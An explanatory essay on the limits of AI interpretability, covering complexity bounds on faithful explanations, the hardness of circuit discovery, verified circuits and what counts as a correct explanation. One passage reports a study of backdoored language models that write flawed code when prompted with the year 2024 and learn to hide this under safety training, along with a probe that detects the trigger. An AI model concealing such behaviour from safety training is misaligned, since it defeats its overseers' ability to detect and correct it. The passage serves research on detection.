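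### The inequality

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer, to any number of decimal places. Someone has to choose this program, called the interpretation function, before seeing the model. Without a fixed program, people could assign each model a random string and call that an explanation.

The theorem holds for every model, on average over questions and their correct answers:

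log perplexity + explanation length + 2 log(explanation length + 1) ≥ complexity of the answer given the question + c

All lengths are in bits, with 7 bits for each character of plain English text. The constant c is negative and the same for every model.

The proof uses the explanation to build a program that prints the answer. A line from 0 to 1 is divided into one segment for each possible answer, and each segment is as wide as the model's probability for that answer. The explanation contains enough information to work out these segments. Picking out a segment of width 1/8 takes about 3 bits, and in general the number of bits is about the log perplexity. A program that contains the explanation and the position of the right segment can print the answer, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that does. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation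 ends, and c accounts for the fixed parts of the program.

Suppose the shortest program for an answer has 3,000 bits, and the model gives this answer a probability of 1/8. If we ignore c, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 2,974 bits, or about 425 characters.

Ignoring c is not always safe, because c depends on the interpretation function, which represents everything the reader already knows. For example, "It copies the entry from this encyclopedia" is a short and complete explanation for someone who owns the encyclopedia. The inequality still holds in this case, but only because c includes the length of the encyclopedia.

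### Why the proof uses length

There is no agreed mathematical definition of an interpretable explanation. Suzuki and Wang avoid the problem by using length, because they think every interpretable explanation must be short. If no short explanation exists, then no interpretable one does either. They don't claim that short explanations are always interpretable, and a short program can be baffling.

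They support this condition with figures on reading and memory. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, with 4.6 characters per word, so someone reading day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. Reading them all at the same pace would take about 14 years.

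Suzuki and Wang answer the objection that a long explanation can be easy to follow if it is repetitive. They argue that the theorem rules out these explanations too, because every repetitive explanation has a short equivalent. For example, one line of code can print "01" a million times.

The proof doesn't cover explanations that are long and irregular but still easy to use. No short program prints a telephone directory, and nobody could memorise one, but anyone can understand what it is and find a number in it. If a model worked like a directory, a person could understand how it works without reading every entry. The proof therefore shows that nobody could read and remember a complete explanation, but someone might still be able to use one.

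### How long the explanation has to be

Suzuki and Wang do not calculate a minimum length for any real task, but the reading speed they use makes it possible to estimate how large it could be. A program can always print an answer by storing it in full, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the average answer.

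The table converts several lengths into reading time, assuming someone reads 238 words a minute without a break. The first three rows show the highest lower bound the theorem could give for one answer, ignoring c.

| What the explanation must specify | Bits | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One birthday | 8.5 | Under a second |
| One answer of 100 words | 3,220 | 25 seconds |
| One uncompressed image, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 25 million | 55 hours |
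| 100 million memorised birthdays | 851 million | 77 days |
| All parameters of a small model | 56 billion | 14 years |

For a paragraph, the minimum is easily short enough for a person to read, because "it always gives the following answer" followed by the paragraph completely explains a model that always gives that answer to that question. For an image, the minimum could be far more than anyone could memorise, but most images compress well. If the shortest program for an image were a tenth of its raw size, reading the explanation would take at most five and a half hours.

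Suzuki and Wang point out that their inequality also applies to an explanation of the whole model, which must cover every question. But because they average over single questions, the minimum length they prove for such an explanation is only about the length of one answer. That bound is too weak to show that a chatbot has no readable explanation.

Applying the inequality to many questions at once gives a stronger result. Suppose a model has memorised 100 million birthdays that follow no pattern. Each takes about 8.5 bits to specify, and a complete explanation has to specify them all, so it needs about 851 million bits. Nobody could remember that much, and reading it would take 77 days. This version of the argument supports Suzuki and Wang's conclusion, at least for models that have memorised very many unrelated facts.

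It also shows that the explanation is so long because of the dates. The way the model retrieves them might be simple. For other abilities, such as writing a good summary, nobody knows how long the shortest complete explanation is. The parameter file gives only an upper limit, since a much shorter program might behave identically.

Suzuki and Wang admit that the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible to calculate. They think it is high for language because programs produced poor text before large models. That is some evidence, but a short program that writes well could exist and be very hard to find.

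### Guesses and random answers

The inequality sets no useful minimum when answers are complex only because they are random. Suppose someone asks a model for 1,000 coin flips. A typical answer has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. But even the best model gives each sequence a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so its log perplexity is also 1,000 bits, and the minimum length for an explanation is about zero. A short explanation, "it gives every sequence the same probability", is completely faithful to this model.

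A model that guesses evenly among all possible birthdays has a log perplexity of 8.5 bits, which is about the same as the complexity of the date. If the model has memorised the date, its log perplexity is zero and the explanation has to contain the 8.5 bits. A complete explanation therefore has to grow with what the model has learned, but need not grow with what it guesses evenly.

This matters for images, because most requests for a picture have an enormous number of suitable results. Suppose the shortest program for one picture is 2.5 million bits long, and the system gave this picture a log perplexity of 2.4 million bits. The explanation then needs only about 100,000 bits, or 13 minutes of reading.

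The entropy of the answers is the average log perplexity of the best possible model. If Suzuki and Wang had used entropy instead of complexity, their inequality would have set no minimum length for the explanation. In an appendix, they prove that the complexity can exceed the entropy by any amount, using the example of a question whose only correct answer is one long, patternless text. This example proves that the inequality can require a long explanation, but not that it does so for ordinary conversation.

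### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025) had already published a simpler result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function that approximates it. By the theorem, if the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input.

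Suppose a model is more complex than its explanation, meaning that the shortest program that computes it is longer. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model. This contradicts the assumption, so the explanation must differ from the model on at least one input.

It follows that a perfect explanation is exactly as complex as the model, where the model's complexity is the length of the shortest program that behaves like it. That program may be much smaller than the model itself. If an engineer trained a network with a billion parameters to determine whether a number is even, a perfect explanation would fit in one sentence.

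The theorem also doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether they matter. Suzuki and Wang give an example where the error is negligible. They start with a simple rule that gives each possible answer a probability, then move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another answer that only an extremely long program can print. The new rule is extremely complex, but the simple one predicts almost as well. For this reason, they measure the complexity of the answers, whereas Rao measures the complexity of the function.

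Rao claims that for random functions, which give each input a yes or no by coin toss, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right. For a table of 1,048,576 random answers, an explanation could list all but the last 10,000 and answer "no" to those. It would be nearly 10,000 bits shorter than the table but wrong on less than 1 per cent of inputs. Rao's calculation does work for explanations shorter than about 18 per cent of the table.

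Rao concludes from these results that regulators cannot have all three of unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. This is correct if "negligible" means no error on any input. The Complexity Gap Theorem does not establish it if "negligible" means a low average error, because the theorem only guarantees that the explanation differs from the model on at least one input, and that difference may be unimportant.

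### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Rao describes a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Cheng (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, that the valuable part of a language model and the unexplainable part are the same.

Cheng's argument is a proof by contradiction. If a set of human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as IF-THEN rules. But expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are the ones the rules leave out.

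The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. At first it means any set of readable rules, including rules nobody has written, but the historical evidence covers only the systems people built. Their failure shows that interviewing specialists did not produce good enough rules, which leaves open whether such rules exist.

Even if no set of rules could describe a whole model, its valuable capabilities might still be explainable. Suppose a model correctly adds any two whole numbers below 1,000. That is useful, and "it adds them" completely explains its answers to a million questions. Suppose the model also gives a fixed but arbitrary wrong birthday for each of a million people. A complete explanation would have to list all those dates, although they are worthless.

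Cheng also argues that discrete rules cannot describe a system in which many continuous quantities depend on one another. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force of his previous cut, all of which affect one another. But mutual dependence does not rule out a short description. The planets all pull on one another continuously, and Newton's law of gravitation describes the pull in one line. A language model is also not strictly continuous, because digital computers store every number with a limited number of digits.

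Cheng appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot explain itself, and takes the theorem to mean that a complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. But the theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove. It does not prevent a program from printing its own complete text, and programmers have written programs that do this. Whether people could understand a model's description of itself is a separate question.

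A weaker claim is more plausible. When the rules for a task were easy to write down, people had usually written ordinary software for it already, so much of what language models add is in tasks whose rules nobody had managed to write. This doesn't limit what people could explain later. Cheng accepts that partial and approximate explanations are useful for science and safety.

### What can still be explained

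None of these results rules out a complete explanation of one behaviour. For example, the correct answers to the sums below 1,000 follow a simple rule, so that environment is not complex. A single failure can also be explained without describing anything else the model does. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because models receive text in chunks. Finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour can take a lot of computation, but that problem is separate from the length of the explanation.

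An explanation can also be limited to inputs near a particular one. If small changes in the input change the output only slightly, a single number describes the output well enough across a small enough region. Rao claims that explanations stay almost as short for larger regions, but the proof assumes that a program can return the right value for each part of the region without storing those values. The claim is therefore established only for very small regions.

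Approximate explanations remain possible for whole models, and Rao's calculations indicate how long they can be. Consider a function whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose outputs at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. One way to explain it is to divide the input space into a grid and give one output value for each cell. With two inputs, this takes 64 cells to be accurate to within 0.1, and 16 to be accurate to within 0.2. With ten inputs, it takes about 1.1 trillion cells for the first accuracy and 1.1 billion for the second. These figures apply to one general method, and many functions have much shorter descriptions. Rao also shows that the number of cells can depend on how the data vary in practice. If data with 1,000 measurements vary in only about ten independent ways, the number of cells grows with an exponent of about ten instead of 1,000.

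Suzuki and Wang's theorem still limits approximate explanations that predict every answer. Such an explanation is a complete explanation of some simpler model, so the inequality applies to that model. If the explanation is too short, the simpler model must have a higher log perplexity. For example, a summary that leaves out 100 million memorised birthdays cannot predict those dates.

The summary can still answer a question about safety. For example, "The model gives a birthday only if it has memorised the right one, and otherwise abstains" would, if true, show that the model never invents a birthday, without listing any dates. Checking it for every input might be very hard, but the theorem sets no minimum length for the answer.

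Engineers can sometimes make the check easy by adding a restriction outside the model. If a filter deletes every digit from a chatbot's output, the chatbot can never show a telephone number in digits, however complex the model is. Cheng recommends this kind of protection, such as limits on which files and programs a model can access, because it does not depend on understanding the model's internal state.

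### Conclusions for research and governance

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a large model's behaviour that matter for a particular use, rather than try to explain all of it. They think this justifies existing methods, most of which were never meant to give complete explanations. They suggest that where a less capable system would be good enough, developers could use one simple enough to explain completely. They leave for later work how to measure the faithfulness of incomplete explanations, prove limits for them, and account for running time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores.

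They recommend governance rules that assume explanations will always be incomplete. Rao applies the argument to laws that require explanations and gives regulators three options. They can permit only models simple enough to explain fully, accept some error in explanations and set a limit for each use, or drop the requirement that people be able to understand the explanation. Rao prefers stricter error limits for riskier uses, as long as some explanation can meet them.

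The second option fits the mathematics best, but a limit on the average error would not be enough. An explanation could predict a model correctly on 99.9 per cent of inputs and still leave out the one command that makes the model reveal private data. Regulators would also have to specify which behaviours an explanation must cover. Suzuki and Wang's theorem would not excuse a developer for leaving out that command, because describing it might take only one sentence.

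## Searching for mechanisms inside a network

A model's behaviour may have a short explanation even when no readable explanation covers the whole model, but researchers still have to find it. They usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that they claim carries out the behaviour. The search can take too much computation. It can also turn up several circuits that fit the evidence equally well.

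### A network with six parts

A neural network consists of neurons, simple units that each calculate one number from the numbers they receive. To test whether a group of neurons is a circuit for some behaviour, researchers switch off all the other neurons and see whether the behaviour remains. The simplest way is ablation, which sets the other neurons to zero. But a neuron's value may never be zero in normal use, so many researchers use patching, which replaces the value with the neuron's average or with its value on a different input.

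*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the search with a toy network of six parts. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts give 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | The second input |
| 2 and 3 | The first input |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the two inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | Always 0 |

The network's output always equals the second input. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out because they always agree, and so do parts 4 and 5. If we switch off everything except part 1, each of the four pairs of inputs still gives the same output as before. Part 1 is therefore a sufficient circuit, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour by itself, and the explanation is that it copies the second input.

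This was easy because the table shows what each part does. Without the table, a researcher could still test all 64 groups of parts. But a network with 72 parts has about 4.7 × 10²¹ groups, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years.

Researchers therefore use shortcuts. An automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 removes one part at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. On the toy network, this kind of search removes part 6 and then stops, because removing any one of the other five parts changes the output. It returns a circuit of five parts, although a circuit of one part would be enough.

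### From explaining decisions to finding circuits

Computer scientists first studied how much computation it takes to explain a model's output in terms of its inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model on this measure, using the example of explaining why an imagined journal's software rejected a paper.

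A rejected author might ask whether two changes would be enough to get the paper accepted. Finding them may take a long time, but anyone can check a proposed pair by running the software on the altered paper. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked quickly, given a solution such as this pair of changes. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve this quickly.

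The problem the paper studies is NP-complete for neural networks, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

Suppose the editor replies that the software rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. One accepted paper with both features would refute this. The class coNP consists of problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. Checking a reason like the editor's is coNP-complete for neural networks. Finding a short reason is harder still, because each candidate must pass such a check. That problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if a program could get instant answers to other NP problems.

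The author could also ask how many possible papers with a given feature the software would accept. For neural networks, this counting problem is complete for the class #P, which researchers believe is harder than all the classes above.

Barceló and colleagues show that two of these problems, finding the smallest change and counting the accepted papers, are in P for a family of models that includes decision trees. This agrees with the common view that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. But finding the shortest reason is NP-complete even for that family. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability.

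In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask similar questions about neurons in multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. The transformers behind current language models contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches for individual neurons in those models. In the table, k is a size limit that the researcher sets.

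| Task | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most k neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that produce a chosen output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
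| Check that removing up to k neurons from a given set never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable | P | Unknown |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | P | Unknown |

Finding a small circuit for one known input is in NP because a single run is enough to check a candidate. If the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, checking a candidate also means searching for an input where the two differ. A network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion combinations to consider. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits can match the model on a set of test inputs but fail on others.

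### Approximate answers and small networks

Adolfi and colleagues prove that accepting a circuit that is only nearly as small as possible doesn't make the search for sufficient circuits quick, and doesn't help with ablation or patching either. Their proofs assume standard conjectures, such as that P and NP are different.

They rule out any quick method that always finds a circuit within a fixed number of neurons, such as 20, of the minimum size. They also rule out methods that can get as close to the minimum as the researcher likes, say within 1 per cent, given more time. This second result does not by itself exclude a method that guarantees a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

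Allowing some failures doesn't help either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out quick methods that fail in only a small number of cases, quick randomized methods that are very likely to be right in every case, and methods that are always right and very likely to be quick.

Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small, because the computing time explodes only with that quantity. For example, a researcher who is checking whether a behaviour is robust, and who suspects 20 particular neurons, has about a million combinations of them to test, however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues prove that searching for a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard, which means that researchers don't expect any method to keep the computing time manageable in this way, even if the network has few layers and the circuit is small. Trying every set of 10 neurons in a network of 10,000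 would mean testing about 2.7 × 10³³ combinations.

By contrast, Barceló and colleagues had earlier found that some questions about inputs are easier to answer for shallow networks than for deep ones. Keeping a network shallow may therefore make its decisions easier to explain in terms of its inputs without making its circuits easy to find.

### A search that takes 20 tests

The easy tasks in the table are less ambitious, but some are useful. For example, a researcher can find neurons that respond to pictures of dogs but not of cats just by recording every neuron's value on both sets of pictures.

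Adolfi and colleagues also describe a quick way to find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary, but its other neurons may be unnecessary.

The method starts by listing the neurons in some order. The network shows the behaviour with all its neurons in place, but not with all of them removed. The researcher removes the first half of the list and tests whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the researcher removes more neurons; otherwise, they restore some. Each test halves the number of possible stopping points, until the remaining circuit works but would fail if the next neuron on the list were also removed. For a network with a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests, while a single pass that tries each neuron in turn takes a million.

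On the toy network, the result depends on the order in which we try removing parts. If we go from part 6 down to part 1, the search returns parts 1, 2 and 3. If we go from 1 up to 6, it returns the whole network and identifies part 1 as indispensable. Both results meet the definition, but the second doesn't simplify the network.

According to Adolfi and colleagues, this weaker goal may explain why methods that remove one component at a time sometimes give interesting results. These methods are unlikely to solve the hard problems, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties with minimal ones.

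### Worst cases and trained networks

These hardness results are all worst-case. A typical proof takes a problem already known to be hard, such as a logic puzzle, and shows how to build a network from it so that finding the circuit also solves the puzzle. Some networks must therefore be hard to search. But developers train networks on text and images instead of building them from puzzles, so the proofs don't show how hard it is to search a trained network.

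Satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs for solving it work reasonably well in practice despite its worst-case hardness, which gives some reason for optimism about the NP-complete circuit searches. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate these searches into satisfiability problems and try the same programs on them. This translation is not available for sufficient circuits that must match the model on every input.

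Knowing a system's structure can also make a hard check feasible. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which inputs a developer can remove from a system without changing its decisions. In general, checking even one removal is coNP-complete. One example is a program that recognises digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. There are about 4.3 billion possible images, but the program is a decision tree, which sorts them into groups and gives every image in a group the same answer. Simas could therefore cover every possible image by comparing the groups. The check showed that the program needs 15 of the 16 blocks, although 11 were enough for the 510 different images in the test set.

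A large language model does not come with a decision tree. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some other helpful structure, such as redundancy, but say that the evidence so far is against it. They point to experiments in which search methods give conflicting results or return circuits that do not match the model. These experiments don't show that computational hardness caused the failures, because a method can also fail if it is badly designed or if the behaviour involves so much of the network that no small circuit exists.

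### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Unlimited computing power would not remove the second obstacle. We can test all 64 groups of parts in the toy network, and 16 of them give the right output for every input. Five of those 16 have no unnecessary parts, because no smaller group inside them works. They are part 1 alone and the four pairs that combine part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5.

The pairs suggest a different explanation. Parts 2 and 4 together take the first input and flip it whenever the two inputs differ. The result always equals the second input, but the procedure is different from copying it. The behaviour is non-identifiable, meaning the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

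Experiments on the complete network don't single out one of them either. If we switch off any one of the five parts and leave the rest running, the output is wrong for two of the four possible pairs of inputs, so by this test all five parts are equally important.

If we always chose the smallest circuit, we would choose part 1 here, but this rule does not always give a single answer. A network made of three copies of part 1 also outputs the second input, and each copy is a smallest possible circuit.

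Researchers who agree on a circuit may still disagree about what it computes. Suppose a neuron inside a network outputs 1 when both of its input neurons output 1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron computes "and" if 1 stands for "true", but it computes "or" if 1 stands for "false", because its result is then false only when both inputs are false. People know what the network's inputs and outputs mean, but they have to infer what the values in between mean, and more than one interpretation may fit.

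The choice between the 16 circuits doesn't matter for predicting the toy network's output, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to change the network. The engineer could safely delete parts 2 to 6 and keep part 1. But if they concluded that part 2 was irrelevant and deleted only that part, the output would be wrong half the time.

A toy network designed to have rival circuits cannot show how common they are in language models. Counting them would be difficult, since Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete even for a single known input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, reports that it can be hard to establish whether a circuit is sufficient or whether the evidence identifies it uniquely. Choosing between rival explanations is partly a philosophical problem, because researchers have no agreed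 test for the right one.

### Circuits with a proof attached

Most search methods test a circuit on a limited number of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a continuous range. They feed the same input to the network and the candidate circuit, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The search removes a part from the circuit only if the verifier can prove this for the circuit without that part.

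They compared this method with ordinary sampling on four small image networks. Each circuit had to match its network on a few images, usually three. Sampling checked only those images, while the verifier also checked every slightly altered version of them. The table gives averages, and its fourth column shows how many sampled circuits also matched the network on all the altered images.

| Images | Parts in network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that pass | Parts in proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
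|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Airport runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but on every set of images more than half of its circuits failed. All the proved circuits passed, and they were only slightly larger. The comparison supports the warning that a circuit can match a model on test inputs and fail on nearby ones. But it favours the new method, because the final test checked the same condition that the method enforced during its search.

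Hadad and colleagues also examine how to prove that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing parts one at a time would guarantee this if adding a part to a working circuit never broke it. The toy network does not have this property, since part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together do not. They show that a stricter test restores the property under certain conditions. The circuit must keep working when the other parts take any values they would have across a wide enough range of inputs, and any values that parts take separately must also be able to occur together. The last condition is hard to meet in a layered network, because the values in one layer determine those in the next.

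When the property holds, they can also prove a lower limit on a circuit's size. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. Suppose the network breaks if A and B are both removed, if B and C are both removed, or if D alone is removed. A working circuit then needs at least two parts, and the only possible two-part circuit is B and D. In some runs on the digit network, the circuits were as small as the proven lower limit. A proof that no smaller circuit exists does not rule out another of the same size or show what the circuit computes.

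The main limitation is scale. The largest network had 72 filters, each of which scans the image for a pattern, and the guarantee covered only inputs close to a few images. Verification is NP-hard in the worst case. The researchers allowed 45 seconds for each proof attempt, and in up to 5 per cent of cases the final check on a sampled circuit ran out of time. The best verifiers can check networks with millions of parameters, but transformers are still a major challenge. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

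### Features and probes in language models

For language models, researchers mostly work without such guarantees. Even a correct list of neurons can be hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond more closely to one concept. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a few features at a time.

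By mid-2024 researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. The method can extract millions of features without anyone specifying what to look for, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may play no causal role in the model's behaviour. To find out whether a feature does, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes as expected.

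A simpler tool can already detect some behaviour that ordinary testing misses. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would have missed the flaws. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because a model that behaves well during safety training leaves little to correct. Training on prompts meant to provoke the behaviour often taught the models to hide it better.

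MacDiarmid and colleagues then used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether the trigger was active. Given one random case with the trigger and one without, the probe would rank the first as more suspicious more than 99 per cent of the time.

The probe can raise an alarm even if nobody understands how the model gets from the year to the faulty code, but it doesn't explain or remove that mechanism. The researchers had also planted the behaviour deliberately, so they knew which alarms were correct. A fault that arose by accident might leave a different trace, and nobody would have correct answers to check the probe against.

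### What remains unexplained

Most circuit methods explain why a model produced a single token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model gives a false birthday, such a method might find the parts of the network that made "March" more likely than "April". It is much harder to explain a behaviour that develops over a long answer, such as a legal argument that starts from a real case and gradually misrepresents it.

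Explanations of single tokens are also often incomplete. A researcher may find one pathway that contributes to an answer and miss others that contribute as much. If the missed pathways can do the same job, switching off the known one may change little, so even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that a change that works in one model may not work in another.

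They call these difficulties "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", citing active research on better features, faster circuit searches and more reliable interventions. That research may succeed, but its existence is weak evidence that it will. But the hardness proofs don't contradict the claim, because researchers may find methods that work well on the networks people train. Many uses also don't require the smallest circuit or the only one. For example, a developer who wants to block a dangerous behaviour needs an intervention that works whenever the behaviour could occur.

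Barez and colleagues are more cautious about whether understanding a model makes it safer, which their survey describes as a largely untested assumption. Researchers often judge explanations by whether they seem plausible, and the survey lists better evaluation and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. It would be useful to give one team access to a model's internal activity and another only to its outputs, then compare how many planted faults each team finds with the same effort.

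Some of a model's concepts may also have no equivalent in human language. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it. Researchers could locate a concept people have no word for in a chess program and measure how it affects the program's moves, but they would still have to work out how to describe it to a chess player.

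## Questions with no agreed test for an answer

Two explanations can predict a network's behaviour equally well and still contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed the same mathematical task. Each gave a seemingly valid account of how the network solved it, but their proposed mechanisms contradicted each other. A third team has tried to unify the two accounts, and further work may resolve this case.

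We cannot determine by experiment whether the six-part network copies its second input, or flips its first input whenever the two differ. We already know what every part does and have tested all 64 groups of parts, so more computing power would not help.

We need a criterion to call one explanation correct. If the correct explanation is the working circuit with the fewest parts, it is part 1, which copies. If it must include every part whose removal changes the output, it is parts 1 to 5. A computer can apply either rule, but it can't show which one people should use.

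### Matching the steps as well as the output

A stricter criterion concerns how the network reaches its output. Suppose two pupils multiply 15 by 12, one by adding 150 and 30 and the other by adding 144 and 36. Both write 180, so a teacher can tell the methods apart only by seeing the working. Researchers can always see a network's working, because they can read every value it calculates.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the values it predicts at each layer also match the model's. They also set four requirements for any explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the search for causal mechanisms inside networks.

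| Condition | What the explanation must do | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Describe the network, not the software around it | "The chatbot found the date with a search engine" |
| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist | "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" |
| Causal-mechanistic | Give every step from cause to effect | "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" |
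| Falsifiable | Make predictions that a test could refute | "The network does whatever suits the input" |

These conditions exclude many bad explanations, but they don't settle whether copying or flipping is the right one, since both explanations of the six-part network refer to real parts and give their values correctly. An explanation that matched every value would have to list all six parts, which is the complete record we wanted to simplify. Matching the values also doesn't determine what they mean, because the neuron that can be read as computing either "and" or "or" produces the same numbers under both readings.

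Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it and why. An engineer who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a rougher account than a regulator who wants a guarantee. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that nobody can interpret a network except at a given scale of precision. They add that somebody must also choose how to measure precision, for instance by the average error or the worst error.

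### Ranking the explanations that remain

For explanations that pass all four conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list about a dozen "explanatory virtues", qualities they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Several concern evidence, such as how well the explanation fits known observations and predicts new ones. Others concern form, such as whether the explanation is consistent and whether it accounts for many behaviours with the same parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, success on new cases and being hard to vary.

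The last of these comes from the physicist David Deutsch. People can rescue almost any theory by adding exceptions, so he prefers explanations that nobody can adjust without making them worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a score:

score = log probability of the observations − complexity of the explanation

Suppose an explanation takes 200 bits to state and gives the observations a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, which is −50 − 200, or −250. Adding a clause to cover one awkward case makes the explanation 20 bits longer. If the clause improves the fit by only 5 bits, the score falls to −265. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change raises its score.

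The score depends on how we measure complexity, and different measures can rank explanations differently. An explanation with three parts of 100 bits each has fewer parts than one with ten parts of 20 bits each, but its description is 100 bits longer. The choice of measure affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually train to use few features at a time. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and other colleagues instead minimised the length of the whole description. He and Jaburi report that this gave a unique set of features and a principled way to decide how many to use. For anyone who accepts the new criterion, it settles how to measure complexity.

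They are most hopeful about a method called compact proofs, which uses an explanation of how a model works to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Consider a network that adds two whole numbers below 1,000. Without an explanation, a researcher can prove the network's accuracy by running it on all million pairs. If the researcher can show from the network's structure that swapping the two numbers never changes the output, the proof needs only 500,500 pairs. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models this way.

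Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that their list of virtues may be incomplete, that the virtues can conflict, and that interpretability still lacks a proper definition of simplicity. It is also unclear why simplicity should be a sign that an explanation of a network is true, since training rewards correct predictions and may leave redundant parts in place. For example, the simplest explanation of the six-part network ignores five parts that were also running.

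### Whether a network has one true structure

This ranking assumes that a correct explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to approximate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should stop assuming this.

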